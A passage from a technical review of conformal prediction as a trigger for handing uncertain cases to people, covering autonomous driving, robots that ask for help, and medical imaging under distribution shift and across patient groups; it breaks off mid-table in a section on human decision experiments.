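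Errors accumulate in the same way. If each object's prediction set has 99% coverage and the objects are independent, all 20 sets in a frame contain the true label only 82% of the time. Dependence also makes calibration data less informative. Ten thousand frames from one drive contain many near-copies of the same scene, so the coverage they produce can vary much more than with 10,000 unrelated images.

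### Uncertain boxes and distances

An object detector marks each object with a bounding box, a rectangle defined by four coordinates. Conformal prediction can give each coordinate an interval, whose width in pixels is the set size. For a predicted distance, the set size is the interval's width in metres.

A fixed limit on pixel width would be a poor trigger, because the same width means more uncertainty about distance when the object is far away. For example, a camera that shows a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall as 100 pixels high at 17 metres would show the same pedestrian as 20 pixels high at 85 metres. If the system estimates distance from height, an error of up to 5 pixels puts the nearer pedestrian between 16 and 18 metres away and the farther one between 68 and 113 metres away.

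The width of a box interval can also reflect doubt about the label. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* that a margin calibrated for cars may be too small if an object labeled as a car is really a truck.

1. Build a set of possible labels for the object, with class-conditional calibration and a miscoverage level of 1%.
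2. For each coordinate, look up the calibrated margin of every label in the set and use the largest.

If cars need a margin of 15 pixels and trucks need 30, an object with the set {car, truck} gets the larger margin of 30. The system can therefore produce a valid box without deciding which label is correct. With 99% coverage for the label sets and 90% for the boxes, the combined guarantee is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%.

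A box is correct only if all four of its intervals are correct. Four separate 90% intervals would guarantee only 60% for the whole box. The simplest way to guarantee 90% is to use a 97.5% interval for each coordinate, but this makes the intervals wider than necessary. Timans and colleagues use a correction that accounts for the correlation between the four errors.

The method reached its targets for both labels and boxes on everyday photographs and on two collections of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K. Using only the detector's top label gave smaller box intervals but missed the label target. The label sets averaged up to four labels, so with targets this strict, a rule that accepts only single-label sets might escalate a large share of the objects.

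Narrow intervals are evidence of certainty only if they have been calibrated. On the everyday photographs, a common method that measures disagreement among five detectors gave intervals about 12 pixels wide on average, but they contained the true box only 21% of the time. With the same type of detector, the simplest conformal version needed 55 pixels to reach 88%. That version gives the same width to every object with the same label set, so the width can't identify a car with an unusually blurred outline. Versions that adapt the width to each object can identify such a car, and they also covered large objects better.

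Timans and colleagues found that misclassified objects tended to have higher uncertainty, which is some evidence that interval width could work as a trigger. They didn't test a width limit or count the errors it would catch. They suggest that a car could instead stay outside the outer edge of the interval.

An object that the detector misses has no box and no prediction set, so no width limit can catch it. A system that relies on set size would drive on without an alarm if the detector overlooked a pedestrian. The guarantee covers only detected objects. In the tests, a detection counted only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered, so the coverage figures also excluded badly misplaced boxes.

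### What a road user is, where it is and what it is doing

A driving system must also determine whether a pedestrian is standing on the pavement or crossing the road. It could build separate prediction sets for the type of road user, its location and its action. If each set has a 2% chance of not containing exactly one label, about 6% of objects will have at least one such set, assuming independence. The separate sets can also allow impossible combinations, such as a walking car when the sets are {pedestrian, car} and {walking, overtaking}.

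*Conformal Prediction for Semantically-Aware Autonomous Perception in Urban Environments* (Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues, 2025) uses knowledge about which labels fit together to refine prediction sets. On two datasets of annotated road scenes, ROAD and Waymo/ROAD++, the method reduced uncertainty by up to 80% compared with other conformal methods and increased consistency between the answers by up to 30%, while keeping the guaranteed coverage.

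Removing impossible combinations could settle some doubtful cases without calling a person. But the refined sets can keep their average coverage and still often miss a rare combination, such as a pedestrian in a motorway lane. Doula and colleagues measure coverage, uncertainty and consistency, but they don't test how to decide when to call a person.

### A separate threshold for abstention

*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses one threshold to build the prediction set and another to decide when the system should abstain. Both thresholds apply to the score −log p, where p is the probability of a label. A label with a probability of 0.30 scores 1.20, and less probable labels score higher.

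The conformal threshold is the usual quantile of the true labels' scores on the calibration set. Since −log p rises whenever 1 − p does, the prediction sets are the same as with LAC. The abstention threshold is the value τ that maximizes

share of unreliable predictions above τ − share of reliable predictions above τ.

For example, a value that catches 80% of the unreliable predictions and withholds 30% of the reliable ones scores 0.5. The formula weights the two shares equally, regardless of how harmful a missed pedestrian or a needless stop would be, and does not limit the number of abstentions.

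Kumar and colleagues used no data from roads, although their title refers to autonomous systems. Their photographs come from ImageNet and from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. As a substitute for the output of LiDAR, a laser scanner, they used ModelNet40, which contains three-dimensional shapes of 40 kinds of object. They added artificial rain, fog, snow and motion blur at five levels of severity and aimed for 90% coverage. The ranges below run from the mildest to the worst results they report.

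| Data | Coverage | Average set size | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.3% to 77.2% (motion blur) | 1.90 to 6.80 | 27% to 58% (motion blur) |
| ImageNet | 90.0% to 91.1% (fog) | 8.81 to 21.09 | about 50% to 63.4% (rain) |
| ModelNet40 | above 84.5% | 1.20 to 2.30 | 13.5% to 46.0% (rain) |

The paper's summary gives an abstention rate that rises from 13.5% to 63.4% with severity, but the lower figure comes from the three-dimensional shapes and the higher one from ImageNet. On ImageNet, the system already abstained on about half of the mildly corrupted images. On CIFAR-100 under heavy blur, the sets missed the true label in almost 23% of cases, although the summary puts coverage above 90%.

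Kumar and colleagues did not use set size alone because, they argue, standard conformal methods offer no principled way to abstain. The singleton rule is one such way, however. A better reason is that the conformal threshold is chosen for coverage, which is a poor guide to how many sets will be singletons. The sets averaged almost nine labels on ImageNet, so the singleton rule might escalate a very large share of the images.

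When the true label is unknown, the abstention threshold must apply to the top label, which makes it Chow's rule again. The system can then answer when the prediction set has two labels and abstain when it has one, and Chow's rule ranks such cases more sensibly than set size does.

The added threshold uses the same probabilities as the prediction set, so if blur makes the classifier confident in a wrong label, neither threshold stops the error. Kumar and colleagues report areas under the curve of 0.96 or more for detecting unreliable predictions on ImageNet, but they don't define when the system "should abstain". They also give no error rate for the accepted images and no comparison with the singleton rule, so their results don't show that the extra threshold is the better trigger.

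### Braking instead of calling a person

Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, built a cruise control that can slow the car at once when its perception is uncertain, without waiting for a person. Three neural networks each use images from two front cameras to estimate the distance to the car ahead and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system combines their outputs into one distance μ and one uncertainty σ. Calibration then supplies a multiplier q, and the interval for the distance runs from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

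The controller must keep at least 10 metres behind the other car, even at the near end of the interval. If μ is 25 metres, σ is 2 and q is 3, the near end is 19 metres, which is safe. If rain raises σ to 8, the near end with the same multiplier is 1 metre. The car must then brake, or accept a multiplier below 1.9 and with it a weaker guarantee. (The real controller also predicts how both cars will move over the next three seconds.)

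Li and colleagues' controller chooses between these options. At every update, it searches for an acceleration that allows a large multiplier, balances this against comfort and speed, and computes the resulting lower limit on the probability of staying safe. If even a multiplier of zero is too large, it brakes as hard as the test settings allow, at 6 metres per second squared.

The system was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its conformal intervals for the distance to the other car widened when that car was more than about 20 metres away and took up very little of the image. They also widened in heavy rain, at night and when the pixels had been deliberately altered. In one run, the car started too close, braked hard and was back at a safe distance after about two seconds. The controller recalculated every 0.1 seconds. Estimating the distance took about 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer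 with a graphics card, and choosing the acceleration took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so computing time is no obstacle to using conformal intervals in a moving car.

The safety guarantee is weaker than the coverage level suggests. To estimate relative speed, the system needs two distance intervals, one from the current images and one from the previous ones. Each can miss with probability up to α, so the guarantee is 1 − 2α. Li and colleagues report good results for distance at 80% coverage, which gives a guarantee of 60%. The guarantee also covers only one three-second forecast, not a whole trip. The system was trained in clear midday weather with a single model of car ahead. Its intervals widened in rain and darkness, but the guarantee doesn't extend to those conditions without a correction for the change in data.

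*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar response in an autonomous racing vehicle. The vehicle's classifier predicts the direction of the track ahead and sets the speed according to five levels of entropy. The car slowed or stopped on a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, and sped up again when the classifier's confidence recovered. The system used no prediction sets, but a continuous measure such as entropy suits speed control well because the car can slow gradually as uncertainty rises.

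Prediction sets can also guide the choice between manoeuvres. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, include a toy driving experiment with photographs from BDD100K. Each photograph has one of eight labels for whether something is close ahead, on the left and on the right. The car can keep going, turn left, turn right or stop. The experiment assigns a loss of 60 to a collision. If the road ahead is blocked, the loss is 3 for a turn and 2 for a stop. If it is clear, the loss is 5 for a turn and 6 for a stop.

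Their rule picks the action with the lowest value of

worst loss in the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss in the set),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Suppose the set contains two labels, "nothing nearby" and "blocked ahead only", and α is 5%.

| Action | Worst loss in the set | Worst loss outside the set | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 60 | 60 | 60 |
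| Turn left or right | 5 | 65 | 8 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the new rule, the car stops. Kiyani and colleagues' rule would make it turn, because it considers only the labels in the set, and if the sides are clear, the loss from turning is at most 5. But the set misses the true label up to 5% of the time, so there might be a vehicle alongside. Turning is the better choice only if α is below 1.7%. Even if the set contains only "nothing nearby", the new rule stops the car when α is above 10%. Below 10%, the car keeps going.

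In the experiment, the loss under the method of Kiyani and colleagues began to rise once α exceeded about 3%, while the new method stayed stable and produced fewer actions that would cause a collision. The setting is very simple, and Wang and Dobriban call it a toy. They judge closeness from an object's position and height in a single photograph, and they set the losses as if stopping never caused a crash, although a car behind might fail to brake. The experiment includes no option to call a person. With these losses, calling would be better than stopping in the example only if its loss were below 6, including any danger while the car waited for an answer.

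### Robots that ask for help

None of these driving tests includes a handover to a human. Doula et al. and Timans et al. report coverage and set or interval size, and Kumar et al. count abstentions but don't test what happens after the model abstains. In the other tests, the car reacts by itself. The closest test of set size as a trigger for human help comes from robotics.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For example, if someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model lists up to four possible next steps and adds "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction with the LAC score then selects a subset. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the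 robot if the right option is missing.

A plan with several steps, like a frame with many objects, can fail because of one bad prediction set. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as a single calibration case and scores it by the step where the correct option has the lowest probability. If the correct options in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the task is scored as 0.35. Any cutoff that includes the correct option at that step also includes the correct options at the other two, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence, even though the steps depend on each other.

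Ren and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Plan success means the robot chose the right steps, and task success means it also carried them out.

| Test | Target | Plan success | Task success | Task success without help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
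| Kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in the sorting test, but the robot needed it in almost every trial. It needed help on 58% of steps. If the need for help arose independently for each of the three items, 93% of trials would include at least one question, which is close to the observed rate. A simpler method that added up uncalibrated probabilities achieved the same plan success but needed help even more often, on 72% of steps and in every trial.

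The KnowNo experiments assume that the person always gives the right answer. They also test planning rather than perception, since KnowNo assumes a correct description of the scene. Much of its uncertainty is about what the person wants, which the person can easily clarify. A robot beside a kitchen counter can also wait safely for a reply, while a car may have to act before its driver is ready to take over.

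A driving system could use the same calibration method by treating a frame, or a whole trip, as one case. The guarantee would then cover all the detected objects in that frame or trip at once. At a 1% miscoverage level, calibrating on whole trips would require at least 99 of them, and the cutoff would have to be loose enough to include the correct label for the hardest object in almost every trip. This would also enlarge the prediction sets for easy objects and trigger more calls for human help.

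*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes KnowNo's set size as a statistical rule for seeking help, in contrast to an uncalibrated confidence threshold. Work building on KnowNo has tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) train the language model to produce more sets with only one action, by penalizing it when the set contains both the right action and another one. They tested this on 400 simulated missions in a small grid world, where the robot had to find, carry and place objects.

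| Coverage target | Steps with help, ordinary training | Steps with help, new training | Missions without help, ordinary training | Missions without help, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The benefit almost disappears at the strictest target, the kind a car would need. The table also shows that small rates add up quickly over a mission. At the 95% target, the newly trained robot asked for help on fewer than one step in ten, but about half of its missions included at least one request.

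KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. In the kitchen test, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but finished the task in only 76%. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address this by predicting the results of several possible movements and adding the option "none of the above". If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier ones without calibration.

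In this system, even a prediction set with only one label can be a reason to call a person. A driving classifier could have a similar label for objects that fit none of its categories. Its developers would need calibration images of such objects, but a new kind of object on the road might look nothing like those in the images.

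## Tests on new sites, unfamiliar images and rare groups

Set size is a useful trigger only if prediction sets are larger for the cases the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Tests on a hospital's own archive can't show whether they are in new settings, because the calibration and test images come from the same source. In use, the data may differ from the calibration data, a difference statisticians call distribution shift.

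The images may change while the diseases stay the same, as with the new scanner brand in the prostate study. A threshold chosen for the old images may not suit the new ones.

Disease frequencies may also change while scans of each disease look the same as before. Suppose one overall threshold covers 99% of healthy scans and 60% of tumours. Overall coverage is 95.1% if 10% of patients have a tumour, but 83.4% if 40% do. The prediction sets for the missed tumours don't grow, because the scans themselves look no different.

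Finally, the classifier may have no label for the kind of input it receives. It computes an unbounded number, called a logit, for every label. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs add up to 1. These outputs depend only on the differences between logits.

| Scan | Logits of the four labels | Top probability | Labels in the set |
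|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20, 12, 11, 10 | 99.95% | one |
| Unfamiliar | 6, −2, −3, −4 | 99.95% | one |

The division removes the effect of the unfamiliar scan's much lower logits. At the worked example's cutoff of 0.30, both scans get a one-label set, so neither goes to a person. A second label would enter only if the cutoff fell below about 0.0003.

### Coverage and set size at new clinics

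Mehrtens and colleagues tested the effects of unfamiliar images and changed tumour frequency separately on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue slides from five clinics. They trained five networks to find tumour in small patches from three of the clinics and built APS sets with 1,000 calibration patches. Coverage held on other patches from the same clinics but fell short on patches from the remaining two. It also failed when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportion of tumour patches. Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new clinics restored coverage there.

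Their test on HAM10K, a collection of images of seven skin conditions, helps explain why a change in how common each condition is can be harmful. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the six other conditions, including melanoma. A clinic with a higher proportion of melanoma cases than the archive would therefore get lower coverage from the same threshold. The shift experiments measured coverage but not set size, so they can't show whether the sets grew when the classifier got worse.

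Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) measured both in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*. They trained networks to sort retinal photographs into five grades of diabetic eye disease and calibrated on 366 images from the same source. They tested the prediction sets on 455 images from another Indian eye clinic. The table gives results for one network at a 90% target.

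| Score | Coverage, original source | Coverage, new clinic | Average set size, original source | Average set size, new clinic | Severe-grade coverage, new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 90.5% | 65.7% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 30.2% |
| APS | 92.8% | 71.0% | 1.36 | 1.65 | 43.1% |
| RAPS | 91.7% | 66.9% | 1.27 | 1.48 | 33.3% |
| Ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 1.51 | 1.87 | 71.0% |

The sets grew far too little to keep covering the right grade as often. With LAC, the share of sets that missed it rose from about one in ten to one in three, while the average set gained only 0.19 grades. The average set held 1.39 grades and none were empty, so at least 61% held exactly one grade, and the system would have graded those images without human review. The clinics differed in both camera and disease mix, with severe disease rising from about 5% of images to 18%, so it's unclear from this test how much each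 contributed to the misses.

The ordinal score keeps the grades in a set next to each other, much like the method for spine scans. Severe disease lies between the moderate and the most advanced grade, so a set that contains both must also contain severe disease. The most advanced grade has a neighbour on only one side, and its coverage didn't improve. With a stronger network and a 95% target, the ordinal score covered 94.5% of severe cases, compared with 75.0% for APS. But the average set held 3.03 of the five grades, which implies at least half of the images would go to a doctor.

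Set sizes changed more in a test by Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*. They trained a classifier mainly on images taken through a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) and tested it on smartphone photographs. The share of singletons fell from 51% to 26%, so the singleton rule would have escalated 74% of cases instead of 49%. Coverage still dropped from 90.4% to 84.2%. Basal cell carcinoma rose from 5% of images to 61%, but Shakir and colleagues had calibrated each class separately, which should protect coverage against a change in disease frequencies alone. Changes in the images therefore probably explain much of the drop.

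Set size can also give no warning at all. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a kidney-disease model, tested on tabular patient data rather than images, that gave every patient at a new site a singleton, although coverage was only about 24% against a 90% target. An operator who watched only set size would have seen no sign of uncertainty. The paper recommends monitoring coverage to detect such failures, but this would work only once the true diagnoses are known.

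### Ambiguous and unfamiliar smears

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared ambiguity and novelty directly. Four experts each labelled 438 small image tiles, taken from 25 cervical smears collected in rural Kenya, as normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or artefact. The experts often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.32 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

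Hagos and colleagues built prediction sets with LAC, APS and RAPS for three neural networks. At α = 5%, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of tiles, depending on the network and score, which is a good result by the usual measure. But across all combinations of network and score, at four values of α, only about 33% of sets exactly matched the full list of labels that the experts had given.

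For a trigger, the number of labels matters more than which labels they are. At α = 5%, between 57.5% and 92.9% of tiles got a set with as many labels as the experts had used, depending on the method and network. The 92.9% came from APS with ResNet-18, which matched the experts' exact labels on only 29% of tiles. On about 64% of tiles, then, the set had the right size but the wrong labels, so a pathologist could be called in correctly but given a misleading shortlist.

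To test unfamiliar images, Hagos and colleagues first added increasing amounts of random noise to the tiles. The sets grew for ResNet-50 but not for the other two networks. The second test used images of bone marrow cells, for which none of the cervical diagnoses can be right, and the sets grew only for EfficientNet-B0. In both tests, the choice between LAC, APS and RAPS didn't affect whether the sets grew. Hagos and colleagues conclude that the response depends on the features the network has learned, so a hospital can't infer from good coverage on ordinary smears that the sets will grow on unfamiliar images.

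### Information lost in the softmax step

The two scans in the first table suggest a remedy: using the logits before softmax discards their overall level. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. A network gave one image a top probability of 1.0 and another 0.998. The first image was easy and the network classified it correctly, but the true label for the second ranked 27th.

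The logits separated the two images better. Akhavan Attar and colleagues summarize them with the negative free energy,

ln(e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + …),

which was 32.5 for the easy image and 14.1 for the misclassified one. For the two scans in the first table, it is about 20 and 6.

Their method multiplies each nonconformity score by a smoothed version of this quantity and then calibrates as usual. Suppose the resulting APS threshold is 15. The familiar scan's top label scores almost 20, which exceeds the threshold, so the set contains only that label. The unfamiliar scan's total never exceeds about 6, so the set includes all four labels and the system calls a person. Rescaling the softmax probabilities with a common temperature, a popular way to correct overconfidence, would not distinguish the scans because their probabilities would still be identical.

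Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested this on novel inputs by showing the CIFAR-100 network photographs of places such as rooms and landscapes. The average set sizes at α = 10% were as follows.

| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 | 6.18 |
| APS with energy | 3.16 | 86.76 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.70 |
| RAPS with energy | 3.13 | 5.53 |

Ordinary RAPS sets barely grew, even though every label in them was wrong. Adding energy made APS sets very much larger but enlarged RAPS sets only modestly, because RAPS penalizes large sets. These averages don't show how many unfamiliar images still received a single-label set. Energy can also fail, because a network can give high logits to an object it has never seen.

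Another signal is how often the classifier was right on similar images. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) measures an image's reliability as the share of correct predictions among its 50 nearest neighbours. When 10% of the test photographs were corrupted, standard prediction sets still reached 90% coverage overall but fell short of it on the unreliable images. The paper's methods raised coverage on those images without enlarging the average set, by giving more labels to unreliable images and fewer to reliable ones.

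### Skin types and patient groups

The same averaging can harm underrepresented patients. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) compared one threshold for everyone with a separate threshold for each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from lightest to darkest. It used photographs of 114 skin conditions.

At α = 10%, separate APS thresholds narrowed the gap in coverage between skin types only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.024 on a measure of pairwise differences. On the same measure, the gap in set size widened from 3.5 to 9.7 labels. The lightest and darkest types had the largest sets. Lu, Lemay and colleagues suggest that sets were large for the lightest skin because its lesions were more often malignant, and for the darkest because it made up only about 4% of the images.

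Cases from a group with larger prediction sets may be escalated more often, but equal coverage across groups doesn't make the automatic decisions equally safe. The singleton error formula shows why in a task with two labels and no empty sets, where group B is harder to classify than group A.

| Calibration | Group | Coverage | Singletons | Singleton error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | A | 97% | 70% | 4.3% |
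| One threshold | B | 85% | 70% | 21.4% |
| Separate thresholds | A | 95% | 75% | 6.7% |
| Separate thresholds | B | 95% | 40% | 12.5% |

With one threshold for both groups, the system sends the same share of each group to a doctor but makes far more wrong decisions in group B. Separate thresholds equalize coverage and send 60% of group B to a doctor, compared with 25% of group A. Even then, an automatic decision is almost twice as likely to be wrong in group B as in group A. To equalize that risk, a hospital would have to directly set the error rate among single-label prediction sets for each group.

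*Beyond Procedure* (2026) discusses equalizing set size across groups instead of coverage. In earlier randomized trials, equal coverage had led to unequal results for people who used the sets as decision aids. If set size triggers human review, equalizing it would spread reviews more evenly but could bring back the extra errors in the group with harder cases.

Comparisons between datasets are weak evidence about the effect of ethnicity itself. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025), most prediction sets held one or two labels in a dataset of mostly Caucasian patients, while most held several in a dataset from a Korean hospital. But the Korean dataset had 12 possible labels rather than 8, and the images came from different sources. Either difference could enlarge the sets even if the model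 handled Asian skin equally well.

### Separate thresholds for classes and clusters

Class-conditional calibration protects coverage when disease frequencies change, but the error rate among cleared patients can still rise. Suppose 5% of tumour patients and 80% of healthy ones get the set {no tumour} and are cleared. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, about 0.06% of those cleared are ill. If 200 have one, about 1.5% of those cleared are ill, although coverage within each class is unchanged.

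A hospital needs many more labelled images if it calibrates separately for each combination of class and patient group. At α = 5%, each combination needs at least 19 calibration cases, according to *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026). Seven skin conditions and six skin types make 42 combinations, so the hospital would need at least 798 images, and far more in practice because some combinations are rare. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether anyone with that much extra data should use it to improve the classifier instead.

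Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, reduce the need for data by pooling classes that behave alike.

1. Set aside part of the calibration data. For each class, record several quantiles of the true label's nonconformity scores, such as the median and the 90% quantile.
2. Group classes with similar quantiles into clusters.
3. Use the remaining calibration data to compute one threshold per cluster, and apply it to every class in that cluster.

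The guarantee holds for each cluster as a whole. If the score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε, each class in it has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. On ImageNet, with the LAC score and a 90% target, Ding and colleagues obtained the average set sizes below. The brackets show the average distance of class coverage from 90%, in percentage points.

| Calibration images per class | One threshold | One per class | One per cluster |
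|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 (5.2) | 354.4 (7.7) | 2.5 (4.9) |
| 20 | 1.9 (5.2) | 23.0 (5.4) | 2.7 (3.9) |
| 50 | 1.9 (5.3) | 5.1 (3.4) | 2.6 (3.1) |
| 75 | 1.9 (5.2) | 4.2 (2.8) | 2.7 (2.8) |

With 10 or 20 images per class, using a separate threshold for each class gave very large prediction sets and less even coverage than a single threshold. Sharing a threshold within each cluster of classes gave smaller sets and more even coverage than separate thresholds did. Ding and colleagues recommend clusters for about 20 to 75 images per class, and separate thresholds once even the rarest class has about 100.

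Clustering helps least with rare classes, where hospitals need the help most. A class with too few images to cluster gets the overall threshold, so prediction sets for a rare cancer can omit the correct label more often than intended. The tests also had at least 100 classes, whereas a brain-scan classifier with four labels has few similar classes to pool.

### Recalibration and weighting

When a hospital can label a sample of its own images, recalibrating on them is the most direct remedy. Besides the CAMELYON17 result, *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a test on blood-cell images from an outside collection. After recalibration on 1,000 of these images, coverage on another 1,000 was 94.6% for a 95% target. At that target, 6.4% of the prediction sets had several labels, compared with none on the original data, so multi-label sets could again trigger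 human review. Recalibrating on a small sample is riskier because the resulting coverage varies widely, as Kladny and colleagues showed.

Recalibration changes the threshold but not the classifier's ranking of cases. If the classifier is confidently wrong on some images from a new scanner, the threshold must be very loose to cover them, which also sends many easy cases to a person.

If recalibration without labels treats the classifier's top answers as the truth, a confidently wrong answer looks like an excellent fit, which tightens the threshold and lets more wrong singletons through. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, replace some of these assumed labels with random ones when the classifier is uncertain. This reduced the loss of coverage on digits and small photographs but made the sets larger,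 and it can't detect errors the classifier makes with certainty.

Weighting keeps the old calibration images but counts some more than others. If severe eye disease rises from 5% to 18% of patients, each severe calibration image gets a weight of 18/5 = 3.6 and every other image 82/95 = 0.86. The threshold is then a quantile of the weighted scores. A hospital needs only the new disease frequencies, perhaps from past patient records, but the method assumes images of each grade look the same as before.

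When the images change, each weight is instead how common such an image is at the new site divided by how common it was at the old one. Researchers can estimate this ratio from unlabelled images, but they must assume that a given image implies the same disease probabilities at both sites. The archive must also contain images like the new ones, so weighting cannot correct for a new scanner whose images are unlike any in the archive.

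The method doesn't always help in practice. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested it on a shift from one group of patients to another, using molecular data from pancreatic tumours. Class-conditional sets had 84.7% coverage with or without weights, below the 95% target.

### Adjusting the level as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no estimate of how the data have changed. It adjusts the miscoverage level after every case whose true label becomes known:

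next α = current α + γ × (target α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.9 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.1. Twelve misses in a row would push α from 10% to below zero, at which point every set contains all labels and a person sees every case.

Over a long stream, this brings the average miss rate close to the target even if the data keep changing. It doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular patient or moment on the road, and it reacts only after errors have happened. In tests on tabular data from the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that the method restored coverage under severe shift but made the sets much less informative.

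The feedback must include automatic decisions. Suppose the system learns the truth only for cases that a doctor reviews. In a two-label task without empty sets, every reviewed set contains both labels, so it counts as a hit. After 100 reviews, α has risen from 10% to 20%, and more cases become singletons even though nobody has checked a singleton. A hospital could prevent this by also sending a random sample of singletons to a doctor. Feedback is easier to get when a car predicts the distance to the vehicle ahead, because it can often measure that distance more accurately a moment later.

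### A separate detector for novelty

None of these adjustments can add a missing label, so a novel image needs its own test. A detector assigns each image a strangeness value, such as its energy or its distance from the training images. Calibration can then limit the number of false alarms. For a new image, compute

p = (1 + number of calibration images at least as strange) / (n + 1).

With 999 calibration images, the detector flags an image (p ≤ 1%) when at most nine calibration images are as strange or stranger. If familiar images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the detector flags at most 1% of familiar images on average. The system then acts alone only when the prediction set contains one label and the detector does not flag the image.

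This calibration requires no novel images, but it doesn't measure how many of them the detector will catch. Shakir and colleagues tested three measures of strangeness, including energy, on 362 images of skin conditions that their classifier had no label for. The measures only partly separated these images from familiar ones, so a threshold that avoids frequent false alarms would miss many novel lesions.

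A shift detector for whole batches is less useful for individual decisions. In the COVID-19 tests, two standard methods flagged a shift in every task, including those where coverage remained good, so an operator couldn't tell from an alarm whether the prediction sets had failed. In driving, a detector for single objects has a different problem, because even rare false alarms add up over many objects and frames.

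## Experiments with reviewers and drivers

Escalating a case prevents an error only when the system would have got it wrong and a person gets it right. Most of the retrospective tests assumed a perfect reviewer, but real reviewers can do worse than the system they are meant to correct. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

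Few experiments have tested escalation. In most experiments, people see a prediction set beside every case, including those the singleton rule would have automated. The results still show how accurate people are on cases that are difficult for the model, and whether a list of possible labels helps or misleads them.

### Prediction sets compared with a fixed list

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with three groups. One group got no help, one saw the model's three most probable labels, and one saw a RAPS set. The researchers chose α so that the sets contained the right label about as often as the fixed lists did, which meant the two kinds of help differed only in length. The sets were shorter on average and grew when the model was uncertain.

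The trial used three tasks. People had to recognize objects in photos taken from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in a Reddit comment, or say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a politician. Each group had 50 people per task, and the trial had 450 people in all. After 20 practice cases, each person answered 50 or 100 test cases and saw the correct answer after every one.

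| Task | Possible labels | Accuracy of the model alone | Average set size | Sets against fixed lists: p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.0008 | 0.7 |

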